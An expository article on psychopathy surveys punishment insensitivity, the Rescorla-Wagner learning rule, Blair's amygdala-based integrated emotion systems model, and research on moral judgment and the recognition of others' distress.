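# Aversive learning, the amygdala and punishment insensitivity in psychopathy

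## Psychopathy and the basics of learning from reward and punishment

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. Psychiatrists who described it in the twentieth century were repeatedly puzzled that their patients understood the rules of ordinary life and knew the penalties for breaking them, yet punishment did little to change how they behaved. The American Psychiatric Association's 1952 diagnostic manual described such people as "profiting neither from experience nor punishment".

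The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, in *Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, described a woman in her early twenties. She showed intelligence on tests and, whenever she applied herself, in her work. She stole from her family, strangers and shops, and ran up bills large enough to put her father in serious financial difficulty. When someone exposed her lies, she usually admitted she was wrong, promised to reform, behaved well for a while and then began again. After several relapses she was still naming her psychiatrist to employers as a character reference. Cleckley wrote that no punishment or deprivation had influenced her in the slightest.

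Some of Cleckley's contemporaries thought that such patients wanted punishment to atone for unconscious guilt. Cleckley had seen no sign of this in his own patients. He suspected that they lacked something, so that they spoke fluently of remorse and loyalty without the feelings that normally go with the words. His evidence was clinical description, and it was biased because people whom punishment had reformed early would seldom have reached a psychiatrist. It also could not show where the failure lay, since a person can state that theft leads to prison without having learned to hold back when tempted. Experimental psychologists study that kind of learning with their own methods.

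AI researchers care about psychopathy because humans are the known case of minds that develop concern for others during life. Psychopathy shows that this process can fail even in people who reason well and can state moral rules.

### Defining and measuring psychopathy

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare turned Cleckley's description into a rating scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the records and scores each of 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present), so totals run from 0 to 40. Hare's manual recommends a cut-off of 30, according to *Psychopathy*, Christopher Patrick's teaching module for Noba. European countries use 25 (van Dongen, 2020, *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*), and some researchers elsewhere also use about 25 when they rate from files alone. A man who scores 27 may therefore count as psychopathic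 in a Dutch study but not in an American one. Psychopathic traits lie on a continuum (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026, *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*), so the cut-off is a convention.

Van Dongen puts the prevalence of psychopathy at about 1% of the general population and 20–30% of prisoners. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (Ramos, Lomba and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that roughly 10% of women in prison meet the criteria, compared with 15–30% of men. Most of the research concerns men.

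Several PCL-R items refer directly to crime, so the scale is awkward to use outside prisons. Researchers who study the general public mostly use self-report questionnaires. In *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, for example, Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) chose 86 young adults from a database of 1,519 by their answers to a 29-item questionnaire. A high scorer in such a group may never have been in court. A null finding (no statistically significant effect) in that group is therefore weak evidence about prisoners with PCL-R scores above 30.

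Statistical analyses sort the PCL-R items into two groups. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, such as grandiosity, deceitfulness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers an impulsive lifestyle and antisocial behaviour. Many researchers split each factor in two, giving four facets: interpersonal, affective, lifestyle and antisocial. Noba gives the correlation between the two factors as about 0.5, so each accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, and two people can reach a score of 30 with quite different combinations of traits. High Factor 1 scores are associated with narcissism, low empathy and planned aggression. They are also associated, to some extent, with low fear and distress once researchers control for the overlap with Factor 2. High Factor 2 scores are associated with impulsiveness, mistrust, reactive aggression and drug problems.

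A learning deficit that rises with Factor 2 alone may have little to do with callousness. Impulsive and antisocial traits occur in all sorts of offenders, as Driessen and colleagues note, whereas the interpersonal and affective traits seem specific to psychopathy. The same caution applies to studies of antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from conduct. Many people who meet its criteria do not have high levels of psychopathic traits; Chinchilla and colleagues use a conservative estimate that one third do.

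Researchers further distinguish primary psychopathy, with low anxiety and emotional detachment, from secondary psychopathy, with high anxiety, unstable emotion, impulsiveness and, more often, a history of childhood trauma. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* calls it simplistic to equate the primary type with Factor 1 and the secondary type with Factor 2, citing a study by Mokros and colleagues in which offenders of the primary type also scored very high on the antisocial facet. The subtypes complicate experiments because a sample that mixes unusually calm people with unusually anxious ones may look normal on average.

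None of these labels applies to a child. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, state that children cannot present with psychopathy. In young people, researchers instead measure callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion), usually through parent or teacher ratings. These traits indicate only an elevated risk of psychopathy in adulthood, but they help to distinguish children whose conduct looks alike. Children who are impulsive and badly behaved but not callous tend to react strongly to stress, according to Noba. Those who are also callous report little anxiety, react less to stressful events and learn less readily from punishment.

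### Cues, actions and consequences

Aversive learning is learning from unpleasant outcomes. Psychologists divide it, like learning from pleasant ones, according to what the learner finds out.

In Pavlovian learning, a cue predicts an outcome regardless of what the learner does. The whine of a dentist's drill comes before pain, and after a few visits the sound alone makes a patient tense. In fear conditioning, the laboratory version, an experimenter shows a neutral cue, such as a coloured square, follows it with a mild shock, and then checks whether the square alone produces a bodily reaction.

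Instrumental learning is learning what an action causes. For example, a bus passenger presses the button, the bus stops, and the passenger presses it again the next day. Reward makes an action more frequent, and punishment normally makes it less frequent.

Two instrumental tasks recur in research on psychopathy. One is passive avoidance, in which a person learns to withhold an action because it has been punished. For example, a driver who gets a ticket for parking in a certain spot stops parking there. In a typical laboratory task, stimuli appear one at a time. Pressing a button wins money for some stimuli and loses it for others, and the participant has to learn which are which. Researchers count how often the participant keeps pressing for the losing stimuli. They also count failures to press for the winning ones, because pressing for everything is a different problem from pressing for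 nothing.

In a reversal learning task, participants first learn which option is rewarded and which is punished. The experimenter then swaps the two, and participants must change their choice. In many laboratory versions, the better option still sometimes leads to a loss. A single loss is then weak evidence of a swap, and participants can make mistakes by switching too soon as well as too late.

Pavlovian and instrumental learning are easier to separate in theory than in behaviour. The driver may avoid the parking space because they have learned that parking there leads to a fine, or because the sight of the street now makes them uneasy. Poor passive avoidance could come from a failure of either kind of learning, which is one reason experimenters test fear conditioning separately.

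### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a short equation for how a learned link grows. For a single cue, after each trial,

V becomes V + α(λ − V).

V is the associative strength of the cue, or how strongly the learner currently expects the outcome when the cue appears. It usually starts at 0. Lambda (λ) is the maximum associative strength that the outcome can support. Many researchers set it to 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not. Alpha (α) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much one trial changes the expectation. The term in brackets, λ − V, is the prediction error, or the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected.

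In an example with α = 0.3 and λ = 1, a shock follows every appearance of a coloured square. On the first trial the learner does not expect a shock, so the error is 1 and V rises by 0.3 × 1 to 0.30. On the second the error is 0.70 and V rises by 0.21 to 0.51. On the third the error is 0.49 and V rises by 0.147 to 0.657. Each increase is smaller than the one before because there is less left to learn. If the square then appears without the shock, λ is 0, the error is −0.657 and V drops to about 0.46.

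The two parameters describe different ways of learning poorly:

| Learner | V after trial 1 | V after trial 2 | V after trial 3 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.657 | 1 |
| Low learning rate: α = 0.1, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 1 |
| Weak outcome: α = 0.3, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.3285 | 0.5 |

Someone with a low learning rate eventually learns the association fully, but someone on whom the shock makes only half the usual impression never does, however many shocks follow. (λ can take intermediate values; *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* treats it as the effectiveness of the outcome, anywhere from 0 to 1.) After three trials the two poor learners look much alike, so they will be hard to tell apart in a short experiment.

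In this model, learning depends on surprise rather than on simple pairing. When several cues appear together, Rescorla and Wagner calculate the error by subtracting the sum of the cues' strengths from λ. If a light already predicts a shock perfectly and a tone is then added, the error is zero, so the tone gains no strength even though a shock follows it every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* counts the model's ready explanation of it among the model's successes.

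Researchers still fit the rule to human data. *Applying Bayesian Multilevel Modeling to Single Trial Dynamics* applies it to human aversive conditioning, with one learning rate for trials on which the unpleasant outcome follows the cue and another for trials on which it does not. Other researchers use the same rule for instrumental learning, with V as the expected value of an action. One of the rule's known shortcomings is its fixed α. A low learning rate works well when the odds are stable, because it keeps a person from overreacting to one odd result, but a higher rate works better when the odds keep changing, as in reversal learning. Driessen and colleagues therefore use a model in which the learner also estimates how fast the odds are changing.

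### The brain regions and the instruments

The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, helps to link cues with the good or bad outcomes that follow them. Animal studies provide strong evidence for this. In the 1950s Lawrence Weiskrantz found that monkeys with amygdala damage failed to learn to avoid a shock that normal monkeys avoided. Later experimenters found that damage before fear conditioning prevents the learned response, and that damage afterwards abolishes it. The amygdala also reacts to harmless but unpredictable events, so its role is not limited to fear.

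The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps select actions based on their past outcomes. It receives dopamine from midbrain cells, many of which fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, a pattern that resembles a prediction error.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, guides choices using information about value, some of which comes from the amygdala. Damage to this prefrontal region can leave an adult disinhibited and socially inappropriate, a syndrome the neurologist Antonio Damasio named acquired sociopathy. The psychologist James Blair built a theory of psychopathy, the integrated emotion systems model, around the amygdala and its links with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, though researchers disagree about how consistent the brain findings are.

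Experimenters cannot observe V directly, so they infer it from choices or bodily responses. The oldest bodily measure is skin conductance. Electrodes on the fingers or palm detect small changes in sweating, which the sympathetic nervous system controls. In the 1960s Hare used these changes as his index of fear. In his countdown task, which *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of later theory, he recorded them while prisoners waited for a shock they knew was coming. However, skin conductance responds to arousal of any kind, including the hope of a prize.

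The startle reflex avoids that problem. A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and electrodes under the eye record how hard. Most people blink harder when looking at something threatening and less hard when looking at something pleasant, so the size of the blink shows whether the body is reacting defensively.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells by a few seconds. Researchers compare the signal between conditions, such as a cue that predicts shock and a cue that does not. The method locates activity far better than electrodes on the skin, but it is indirect. A weak signal from the amygdala may mean the region works poorly, or only that the person was attending to something else.

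All these instruments measure automatic reactions rather than feelings, so a flat skin-conductance trace before a shock does not establish that the person felt no fear. Ramos and colleagues cite a review and meta-analysis that found much less robust evidence for reduced conscious fear in psychopathy than for weakened automatic responses to threat.

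## The integrated emotion systems model

In 1995 James Blair proposed that people have a built-in brake on violence, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. He took the idea from studies of animals. In many social species, an attacker stops when its opponent signals submission. A dog, for example, usually stops biting a rival that bares its throat. Blair suggested that distress cues, such as a frightened face or crying, have a similar effect on people.

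*Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006) described how the brake was supposed to work. A sad or fearful expression increases the observer's bodily arousal, draws attention and activates threat circuits in the brainstem, which usually makes the observer freeze. This happens whether or not the observer knows that anyone is being violent. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites some evidence for such a reflex in childhood, from a study in which distress cues such as a sad face stopped children's aggression.

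Blair also proposed that the mechanism contributes to learning. When a child hits someone and the victim cries, the child comes to link the thought of hitting with the crying, until the thought alone activates the mechanism. On this account, the link does not form in people with psychopathy.

This challenged the common view that children learn morality by being punished. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, said there was no evidence for that view. The research they cited indicated that children learn best when someone directs their attention to the victim, and that much of this happens among teachers and classmates, away from parents. They added that people with psychopathy do well on difficult tests of working out what others think, which would mean they know the victim is suffering, but that their bodies do not react to others' distress.

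The philosopher Shaun Nichols made two objections to the theory in 2002, and Blair and colleagues took both seriously. First, the mechanism might explain why hitting seems bad, but not why people also disapprove of talking in class, which doesn't make anyone cry. Second, earthquakes cause great distress, and people think they are terrible but not morally wrong. The mechanism also responded only to other people's distress, so it couldn't explain why experimenters were reporting that people with psychopathy learned poorly from electric shocks and from losing money.

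### How an act comes to feel bad

Blair's replacement, the integrated emotion systems model, treats another person's distress as one unpleasant outcome among many. The learning is the same kind that makes a patient dread the dentist's drill. Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, sets out the sequence, which runs as follows for a boy who grabs a toy from a girl:

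1. The girl cries. Her crying is unpleasant to the boy without any training, as a shock would be.
2. His amygdala links the act of grabbing, which the temporal cortex represents, with that unpleasantness.
3. The next time he thinks of grabbing a toy, the thought activates the amygdala, which sends an expectation of something unpleasant to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.
4. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents the expected outcome as good or bad, and other brain systems use that value to choose what to do.

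After enough repetitions, the act feels bad to the boy before he does it. Blair calls this reaction an "automatic moral attitude". The boy could also acquire it by watching another child grab.

*Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, an earlier chapter by Blair, uses conditioning research to explain why a smack from a parent would not teach the same lesson as a victim's distress. Learners associate an unpleasant outcome with whatever predicts it most reliably. A smack often comes long after the offence, and only if someone willing to smack is around, so its best predictor is the parent, and the child learns to fear the parent. A victim's distress follows the harmful act immediately and nearly every time, so the act is its best predictor.

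The chapter models the amygdala as a system in which the connection between two groups of cells strengthens whenever both are active at once. Blair saw at least three ways this could go wrong in psychopathy. Too little information about the unpleasant event may reach the amygdala, its cells may respond too weakly, or the connections may not strengthen enough even when the cells fire normally. In terms of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, weak input and weak firing both resemble a weak outcome (a low λ), while poor strengthening resembles a low learning rate (a low α). Blair doubted that experimenters would soon be able to separate these possibilities, because all three weaken aversive learning.

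Blair suspects the root cause is largely genetic. In a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins, genetic differences accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in callous-unemotional traits at ages seven and nine. He thinks abuse and neglect are less plausible root causes because they tend to make the amygdala react more strongly to threat, whereas his theory requires a weaker reaction. This argument fits primary psychopathy, but the secondary type, in which childhood trauma is more common, may well have a different cause.

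### A toy case

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Blair. Suppose that taking the toy is worth +1 to the boy, and that the girl's crying costs him 2s, where s is his sensitivity to distress. Once he has learned what to expect, taking the toy is worth

1 − 2s.

This is positive whenever s is below 0.5, so the act stays attractive.

He does not know the cost at the start. If he learns it by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3, his expected cost starts at 0 and moves towards 2s each time he takes a toy and sees the result:

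| Sensitivity to distress (s) | Eventual value of taking the toy | Times he takes it before the expected cost exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 6 |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | No limit |
| 0.2 | +0.6 | No limit |

A boy with full sensitivity but a learning rate of 0.1 would need seven episodes to learn to stop. The boy with s = 0.4 never learns to stop, although his sensitivity is not far below that of the boy with s = 0.6. A modest difference in sensitivity can therefore produce a large difference in behaviour, at least when the toy has a moderate value. If the toy were worth 3, even the boy with s = 1 would take it, and if it were worth 0.3, even the boy with s = 0.2 would leave it alone.

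The illustration leaves out scolding, friendship and everything else that might stop a child from stealing toys. It also treats s as fixed for the boy, though it might change from moment to moment with his attention to the victim.

### Weak rewards, attachment and aggression

Blair's model predicts trouble with reward as well as punishment, because the amygdala's signals to the prefrontal cortex carry expectations of both good and bad outcomes. Theories based on a lack of fear predict trouble only with punishment. Blair cites a 2006 experiment in which people with psychopathy made poor decisions based on reward information as well as punishment information.

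Words acquire emotional associations through experience, such as unpleasant ones for "murder" and pleasant ones for "love". Most people recognize a string of letters as a real word faster when the word is emotional. According to Blair's chapter, people with psychopathy don't show this advantage. The result fits a general weakness in emotional learning, but it could also mean that they attend only to the task of spotting real words.

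Weak reward learning might explain poor attachment. A baby normally comes to associate a parent with food, warmth and smiles, and wants the parent nearby. Ben Shalom (2022), in *The amygdala–insula–medial prefrontal cortex–lateral prefrontal cortex pathway and its disorders*, suggests that people with psychopathy may have found their carers less rewarding and so had less reason to seek their company. A smile rewards whoever caused it, so responses to happy faces are relevant as well as responses to sad ones. This explanation is speculative because poor attachment in an adult could have many other sources.

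The account of aggression is more developed. Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an explosive response to threat or frustration, from instrumental aggression, which serves a goal, as in a mugging. Several conditions raise the risk of reactive aggression, including childhood bipolar disorder and acquired sociopathy. Psychopathy is unusual because it raises the risk of both. Blair's model attributes the instrumental aggression to a failure of learning. Most people who want money do not seriously consider mugging someone, because the thought of the victim's fear repels them. Someone who never learned that association chooses between mugging and other ways of getting money mainly by the likely gain.

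The emotional deficit alone therefore does not make anyone violent. The boy with s = 0.2 values the stolen toy at 0.6, so he takes an identical unused toy, worth 1, if one is available. Blair similarly argues that poverty supplies a motive for antisocial behaviour. The full syndrome, which includes that behaviour, is less common among people of higher socioeconomic status, whereas the emotional component is unrelated to status. Metapsychology's *The Psychopath*, a review of a book that Blair wrote with two colleagues, adds intelligence, which also affects whether a person has acceptable means of getting what they want.

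### What the model predicts

Because one learning system serves so many purposes, the model predicts problems in tasks that otherwise have little in common:

| Area | Prediction for people with psychopathy | Reason within the model |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Weak bodily reactions to sad and fearful faces, and poor recognition of them | These expressions are the unpleasant outcomes from which people learn not to harm |
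| Fear | Weak fear conditioning, little arousal before an expected shock, and little increase in the startle blink when looking at something threatening | The amygdala links cues of all kinds to unpleasant outcomes |
| Passive avoidance | Too many responses to stimuli that bring losses | A weak signal from the amygdala leaves the punished response in place |
| Reversal learning | Trouble noticing that a rewarded choice is now punished, especially when the change is gradual | The frontal cortex detects a change by comparing the outcome with an expectation from the amygdala |

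The combination of results matters more than any single row. Someone who fears shocks normally but is unmoved by crying would fit the older violence inhibition mechanism better than the integrated emotion systems model that replaced it. If a person fails these tasks only while concentrating on something else, the results would fit Joseph Newman's theory of response modulation, in which people with psychopathy miss threat and distress information when it is unrelated to their current goal.

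Passive avoidance is particularly useful for locating the problem. Animals with amygdala damage do badly at it, but Blair cites evidence that animals with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, do not. Poor reversal learning is less informative because damage to either region, or to the connections between them, could cause it.

The model's predictions are not always confirmed. In *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) used the model to predict weaker frown-muscle responses to sad and happy faces in psychopaths, but found no significant group differences among 261 men.

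### Can people with psychopathy tell harm from rule-breaking?

If harmful acts feel bad because of the victim's distress, they should seem wrong whether or not a rule forbids them. Talking in class, which harms no one, should seem wrong only if the teacher objects. Psychologists call this the moral/conventional distinction, and children make it from a little over age three. They usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would be fine.

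Whether children judge an act to be a moral offence or a breach of convention seems to depend on whether it has a victim. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologist Judith Smetana described acts to children using the nonsense word "dool". They treated dool as a moral offence when told that X had "done dool" and made Y cry, but as a breach of convention when told that the teacher had scolded X for it. A theory that relies on punishment alone has difficulty explaining this difference, because adults punish both kinds of act.

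Blair predicted that people with psychopathy would not make the moral/conventional distinction, and he tested this in adult offenders in 1995. Dolan and Fullam (2010) reused his materials and list them in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*. Four stories involved harm: a child hits another, knocks another over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. The other four involved convention: a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out without permission, and another turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the experimenter asked whether the act was OK, how bad it was from 1 to 10, why it was bad, and whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it.

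The offenders with psychopathy treated the two kinds of act alike and seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. The theory predicts that, without a learned link to distress, hitting would seem to them like talking in class, wrong only because someone forbids it. But Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair's small group made the opposite mistake, tending to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Prisoners may say this because they want to look reformed, in which case their answers may be a poor guide to what they think.

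Results from young people were mixed. Blair found that children with psychopathic traits judged the stories much as other children did under ordinary rules, but distinguished the two kinds of act less clearly once the teacher gave permission. Dolan and Fullam tested 115 adolescent offenders and also found no group difference in the distinction under ordinary rules. When the teacher gave permission, high scorers on psychopathy distinguished the acts less than medium scorers did. High scorers also tended to rate both kinds of act as more permissible than low scorers did, whereas Blair's adults had been unusually strict. It is hard to explain both patterns with a single deficit.

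In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, designed to reduce strategic answering. Total psychopathy score did not predict performance, but some individual facets of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The study is considerably more informative than Blair's original one, and it makes it unlikely that psychopathic offenders have a general inability to recognise moral wrongs.

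Other kinds of moral test give similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants responded to dilemmas about harming one person to save several. In others, they judged which reasons mattered most in a moral problem. Psychopathy correlated 0.16 with unusual decisions in the dilemmas and 0.10 with less developed reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Some difference in moral understanding may remain. A study of American online workers, reviewed in *Beyond Trolleyology*, suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of what society condemns.

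These results mainly weaken Blair's assumption that drawing the moral/conventional distinction is a sign of having learned from others' distress. A person can sort the stories correctly by remembering what parents and teachers say about hitting, even if they don't find the thought of hitting at all unpleasant. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and similarly concluded that such offenders know right from wrong but do not care. To find out whether the prospect of a harmful act feels bad, experimenters need to measure bodily reactions or actual choices rather than rely on verbal judgments.

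### Later revisions

Blair has revised the model in several ways since it replaced the violence inhibition mechanism. By 2006 he and his colleagues had limited its moral claims to what they call care-based morality, which concerns acts that harm others. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* notes that Blair counts theft and damage to property as harm too.

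They proposed a separate system for conventions in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobes, that responds to other people's anger. For example, a pupil keeps quiet in class because talking would annoy the teacher. If the teacher allows talking, the pupil no longer expects anger and sees nothing wrong with talking. A victim of harm, however, would still cry even if the teacher had allowed the harm. They proposed this system in response to Nichols's objection that the original theory could not explain convention.

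Blair reports that people with psychopathy recognise breaches of convention and social blunders normally, so he suggests that this second system may be intact. But this is puzzling, because learning which acts make a teacher angry is also learning from an unpleasant outcome, which people with psychopathy are bad at according to the model.

The objection about earthquakes was harder to answer. Blair and colleagues argue that a child can learn to find harm aversive without understanding other minds. They point out that autistic children, who often have difficulty with this, do make the moral/conventional distinction. But much moral judgment depends on whether someone meant to cause the harm, and judging that requires understanding intentions. In 2007 Blair acknowledged that his model explains how someone comes to see an act as bad and to be avoided, but not what more it takes to see it as immoral.

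Blair also revised his initial emphasis on the amygdala, because tests of response control suggested an additional impairment. In one such test, participants press a button for every letter except X. The test involves no rewards or punishments to learn from, so it should depend little on the amygdala, but it does activate the orbitofrontal cortex. In two of three studies using tests of this type, people with psychopathy did worse than others. Adults with psychopathy also had trouble with abrupt, obvious reversals of reward and punishment, while children with psychopathic tendencies had trouble only with subtler ones.

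Blair's chapter offers several explanations for the frontal problem. Separate genetic influences might affect the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, years of weak input from the amygdala might disrupt the development of the orbitofrontal cortex, or heavy drinking and drug use might damage it. By 2007 he thought both regions were probably involved, but he acknowledged that brain scans could not confirm this, since low prefrontal activity might simply reflect a weak signal from the amygdala. The decisive evidence would be abnormal prefrontal activity during a task that does not involve the amygdala.

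Blair concludes that psychopathy impairs only some of the amygdala's functions. People with psychopathy can judge a person's state of mind from the eyes as well as other people can, although this ability also seems to depend on the amygdala. Selective impairment fits the facts better than a general failure would, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a null finding concerns a function that psychopathy spares. For such a finding to count clearly against the theory, Blair would have to specify those functions in advance.

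## Responses to other people's distress

According to the integrated emotion systems model, other people's distress should affect people with psychopathy less than it affects people without it. Researchers have looked for weaker responses in sweating, heart rate, facial muscles, eye movements and brain activity. They have also asked people to name the emotion on a face, but this tests a different ability, because someone can recognise fear without being troubled by it.

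### Sweating, heart rate and facial muscles

*The Psychopathic Individual* (Blair, 1997) describes an experiment on 36 prisoners, 18 with psychopathy according to the PCL-R and 18 without. Blair's team recorded their skin conductance while showing them slides of distress cues, threatening things and neutral things. The prisoners with psychopathy reacted less than the others to the distress slides, but the groups did not differ significantly in their reactions to the threatening or neutral slides.

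Blair explained this result with his theory at the time, the violence inhibition mechanism. The result fits that theory better than it fits his later model. But with 18 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was nearly a full standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), so the team could easily have missed a moderate weakness in the response to threat.

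Other bodily measures give mixed results. The heart slows briefly when something catches a person's attention. In *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses*, people who scored high on callousness questionnaires showed less of this slowing than low scorers when they saw pictures of distress. They also rated the pictures as having less emotional impact. Only the low scorers' hearts reacted more to pictures of distress than to neutral ones.

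Pupils widen with emotional arousal, but *As Far as the Eye Can See* found no relationship between interpersonal and affective psychopathic traits and the pupil's response to images, still faces, moving faces or sounds. Participants' pupils widened more for negative material than for neutral, so the measure was working. The paper suggests that participants' sex may matter, since it tested both sexes whereas the skin-conductance studies it cites tested only men. However, Ramos and colleagues cite evidence that women with higher psychopathic traits also show a weaker startle response to others' distress.

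Künecke and colleagues found no group differences in a facial-muscle experiment that was large for this field. About 80 of the men tested were offenders with high psychopathy scores. The men watched 304 short clips in which a neutral face turned angry, happy or sad, or just blinked, and they chose the matching emotion. People tend to slightly copy the expressions they see, so electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that pulls the eyebrows into a frown.

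None of the clips showed fearful faces, because this muscle does not react to them reliably. The task required every participant to study the expressions. The result is therefore evidence against a general inability to respond to sad faces, but it does not show how these men would react to a sad face they had no reason to look at.

### Recognising emotions in faces and voices

In 2008 Abigail Marsh and Blair published a meta-analysis of 20 studies of antisocial people. According to Künecke and colleagues, it found that these people were worse at recognizing fear and sadness, as Blair's theory predicted, and that the deficit was largest for fear.

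Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues (2012), in *Not just fear and sadness*, analyzed 26 studies of psychopathy with 1,376 participants and reached a different conclusion. They found significant deficits in recognizing several emotions, in voices as well as faces, and in adults as well as young people. For faces, these emotions included happiness and surprise. Dawel and colleagues consider this consistent with amygdala dysfunction, because the amygdala has a broad role in processing emotion. That may be right, but participants who made little effort would also score poorly across emotions.

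The two meta-analyses covered somewhat different groups of people. Marsh and Blair included antisocial people in general, and found no difference when they directly compared those with and without psychopathy. *Facial affect processing in incarcerated violent males*, a systematic review, found that violent offenders as a group had trouble with fearful, angry and disgusted faces. Some of the fear deficit may therefore be associated with antisocial behaviour, whether or not the person is callous.

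Fairchild, Van Goozen and colleagues (2009), in *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents*, partly separated the effects of conduct problems from those of psychopathic traits. They showed photographs that blended two expressions, such as 70% fear with 30% surprise, to 81 boys with conduct disorder or a milder related diagnosis and 40 other boys. Boys whose conduct problems had begun before the age of ten were worse than the comparison boys at recognizing anger, disgust and happiness. Among the boys with conduct problems, those high in psychopathic traits were worse than the rest at recognizing fear (r = 0.34), sadness (r = 0.37) and surprise (r = 0.31). Researchers usually call an r of 0.3 a medium effect.

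This pattern is closer to Marsh and Blair's findings than to Dawel's, although surprise is not a sign of distress. Tests of this kind are also poor at ruling out a problem recognizing happiness. The comparison boys correctly named 98% of the happy faces but only 74% of the angry ones, so the happy faces were too easy to reveal much.

Adults with high psychopathy appear to be slightly worse than other adults at recognizing emotions in faces. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition (2025)* pools 13 studies and reports a difference of 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen adult with high psychopathy would do worse than a randomly chosen comparison adult about 57% of the time (50% would mean no difference). The estimate combines all six emotions, so it doesn't show whether recognition of fear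 is especially impaired. In over half of the studies that reported PCL-R scores, the high-psychopathy group averaged below 30, which may have made the difference smaller.

Some careful studies found no deficit in recognising facial expressions. Glass and Newman (2006), in *Recognition of facial affect in psychopathic offenders*, tested 111 male prisoners, 50 of them with PCL-R scores of 30 or more, and the high scorers recognised expressions as well as the low scorers did. The way participants answer may also affect the results. Künecke and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Wilson, Juodis and Porter in which the deficits for fear, sadness and anger were larger when participants had to answer in words.

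The deficit in recognizing fear is too small to explain much of the callousness in psychopathy. Most people with high psychopathy scores can tell when somebody is frightened, at least when a researcher asks them to.

### Brain responses to fearful faces

Brain scans can measure people's responses to faces without requiring them to name the emotion shown. In 2008 Marsh and colleagues scanned 12 young people with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits and 12 healthy ones. The amygdala responded less to fearful faces in the first group. Jones and colleagues found the same in 2009 when they compared 17 boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits to 13 boys in a comparison group. In 2012 Viding and colleagues found a weaker response even when the images of fearful eyes were masked, meaning that another picture replaced them almost at once. In 2014 Lozier and colleagues reported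 that the amygdala's response to fear statistically mediated the link between callous-unemotional traits and proactive (instrumental) aggression. Blair's model requires this link, but correlational evidence cannot establish causation.

Results from adults conflict. In a study by Decety and colleagues, cited in *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes*, the amygdala responded less to fearful and sad faces in criminals with psychopathy. But in an earlier study cited by Fairchild and colleagues, adults with psychopathy showed no difference in the amygdala, only a weaker response in the fusiform gyrus, which helps to process faces.

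Berluti, Ploe and Marsh (2023), in *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, combined 23 brain-scanning studies covering 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They found no differences between the groups in whole-brain responses to fearful faces, even at a lenient statistical threshold. In a separate analysis of the amygdala, the young people with conduct problems had a weaker response to fearful faces and unpleasant pictures on the right side, but not on the left.

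The right-sided result is modest, and Berluti and colleagues did not correct it for the number of places they tested. They report Z-scores, which combine the size of a difference with how precisely it was measured. Using the sample sizes to convert the Z-score for all tasks together gives a difference of very roughly 0.3 standard deviations. This is probably too high, because the score comes from the point in the amygdala where the difference was strongest. PsyPost's *Youth with conduct problems may have diminished activity in brain areas*, a news report on the paper, calls the differences "very small".

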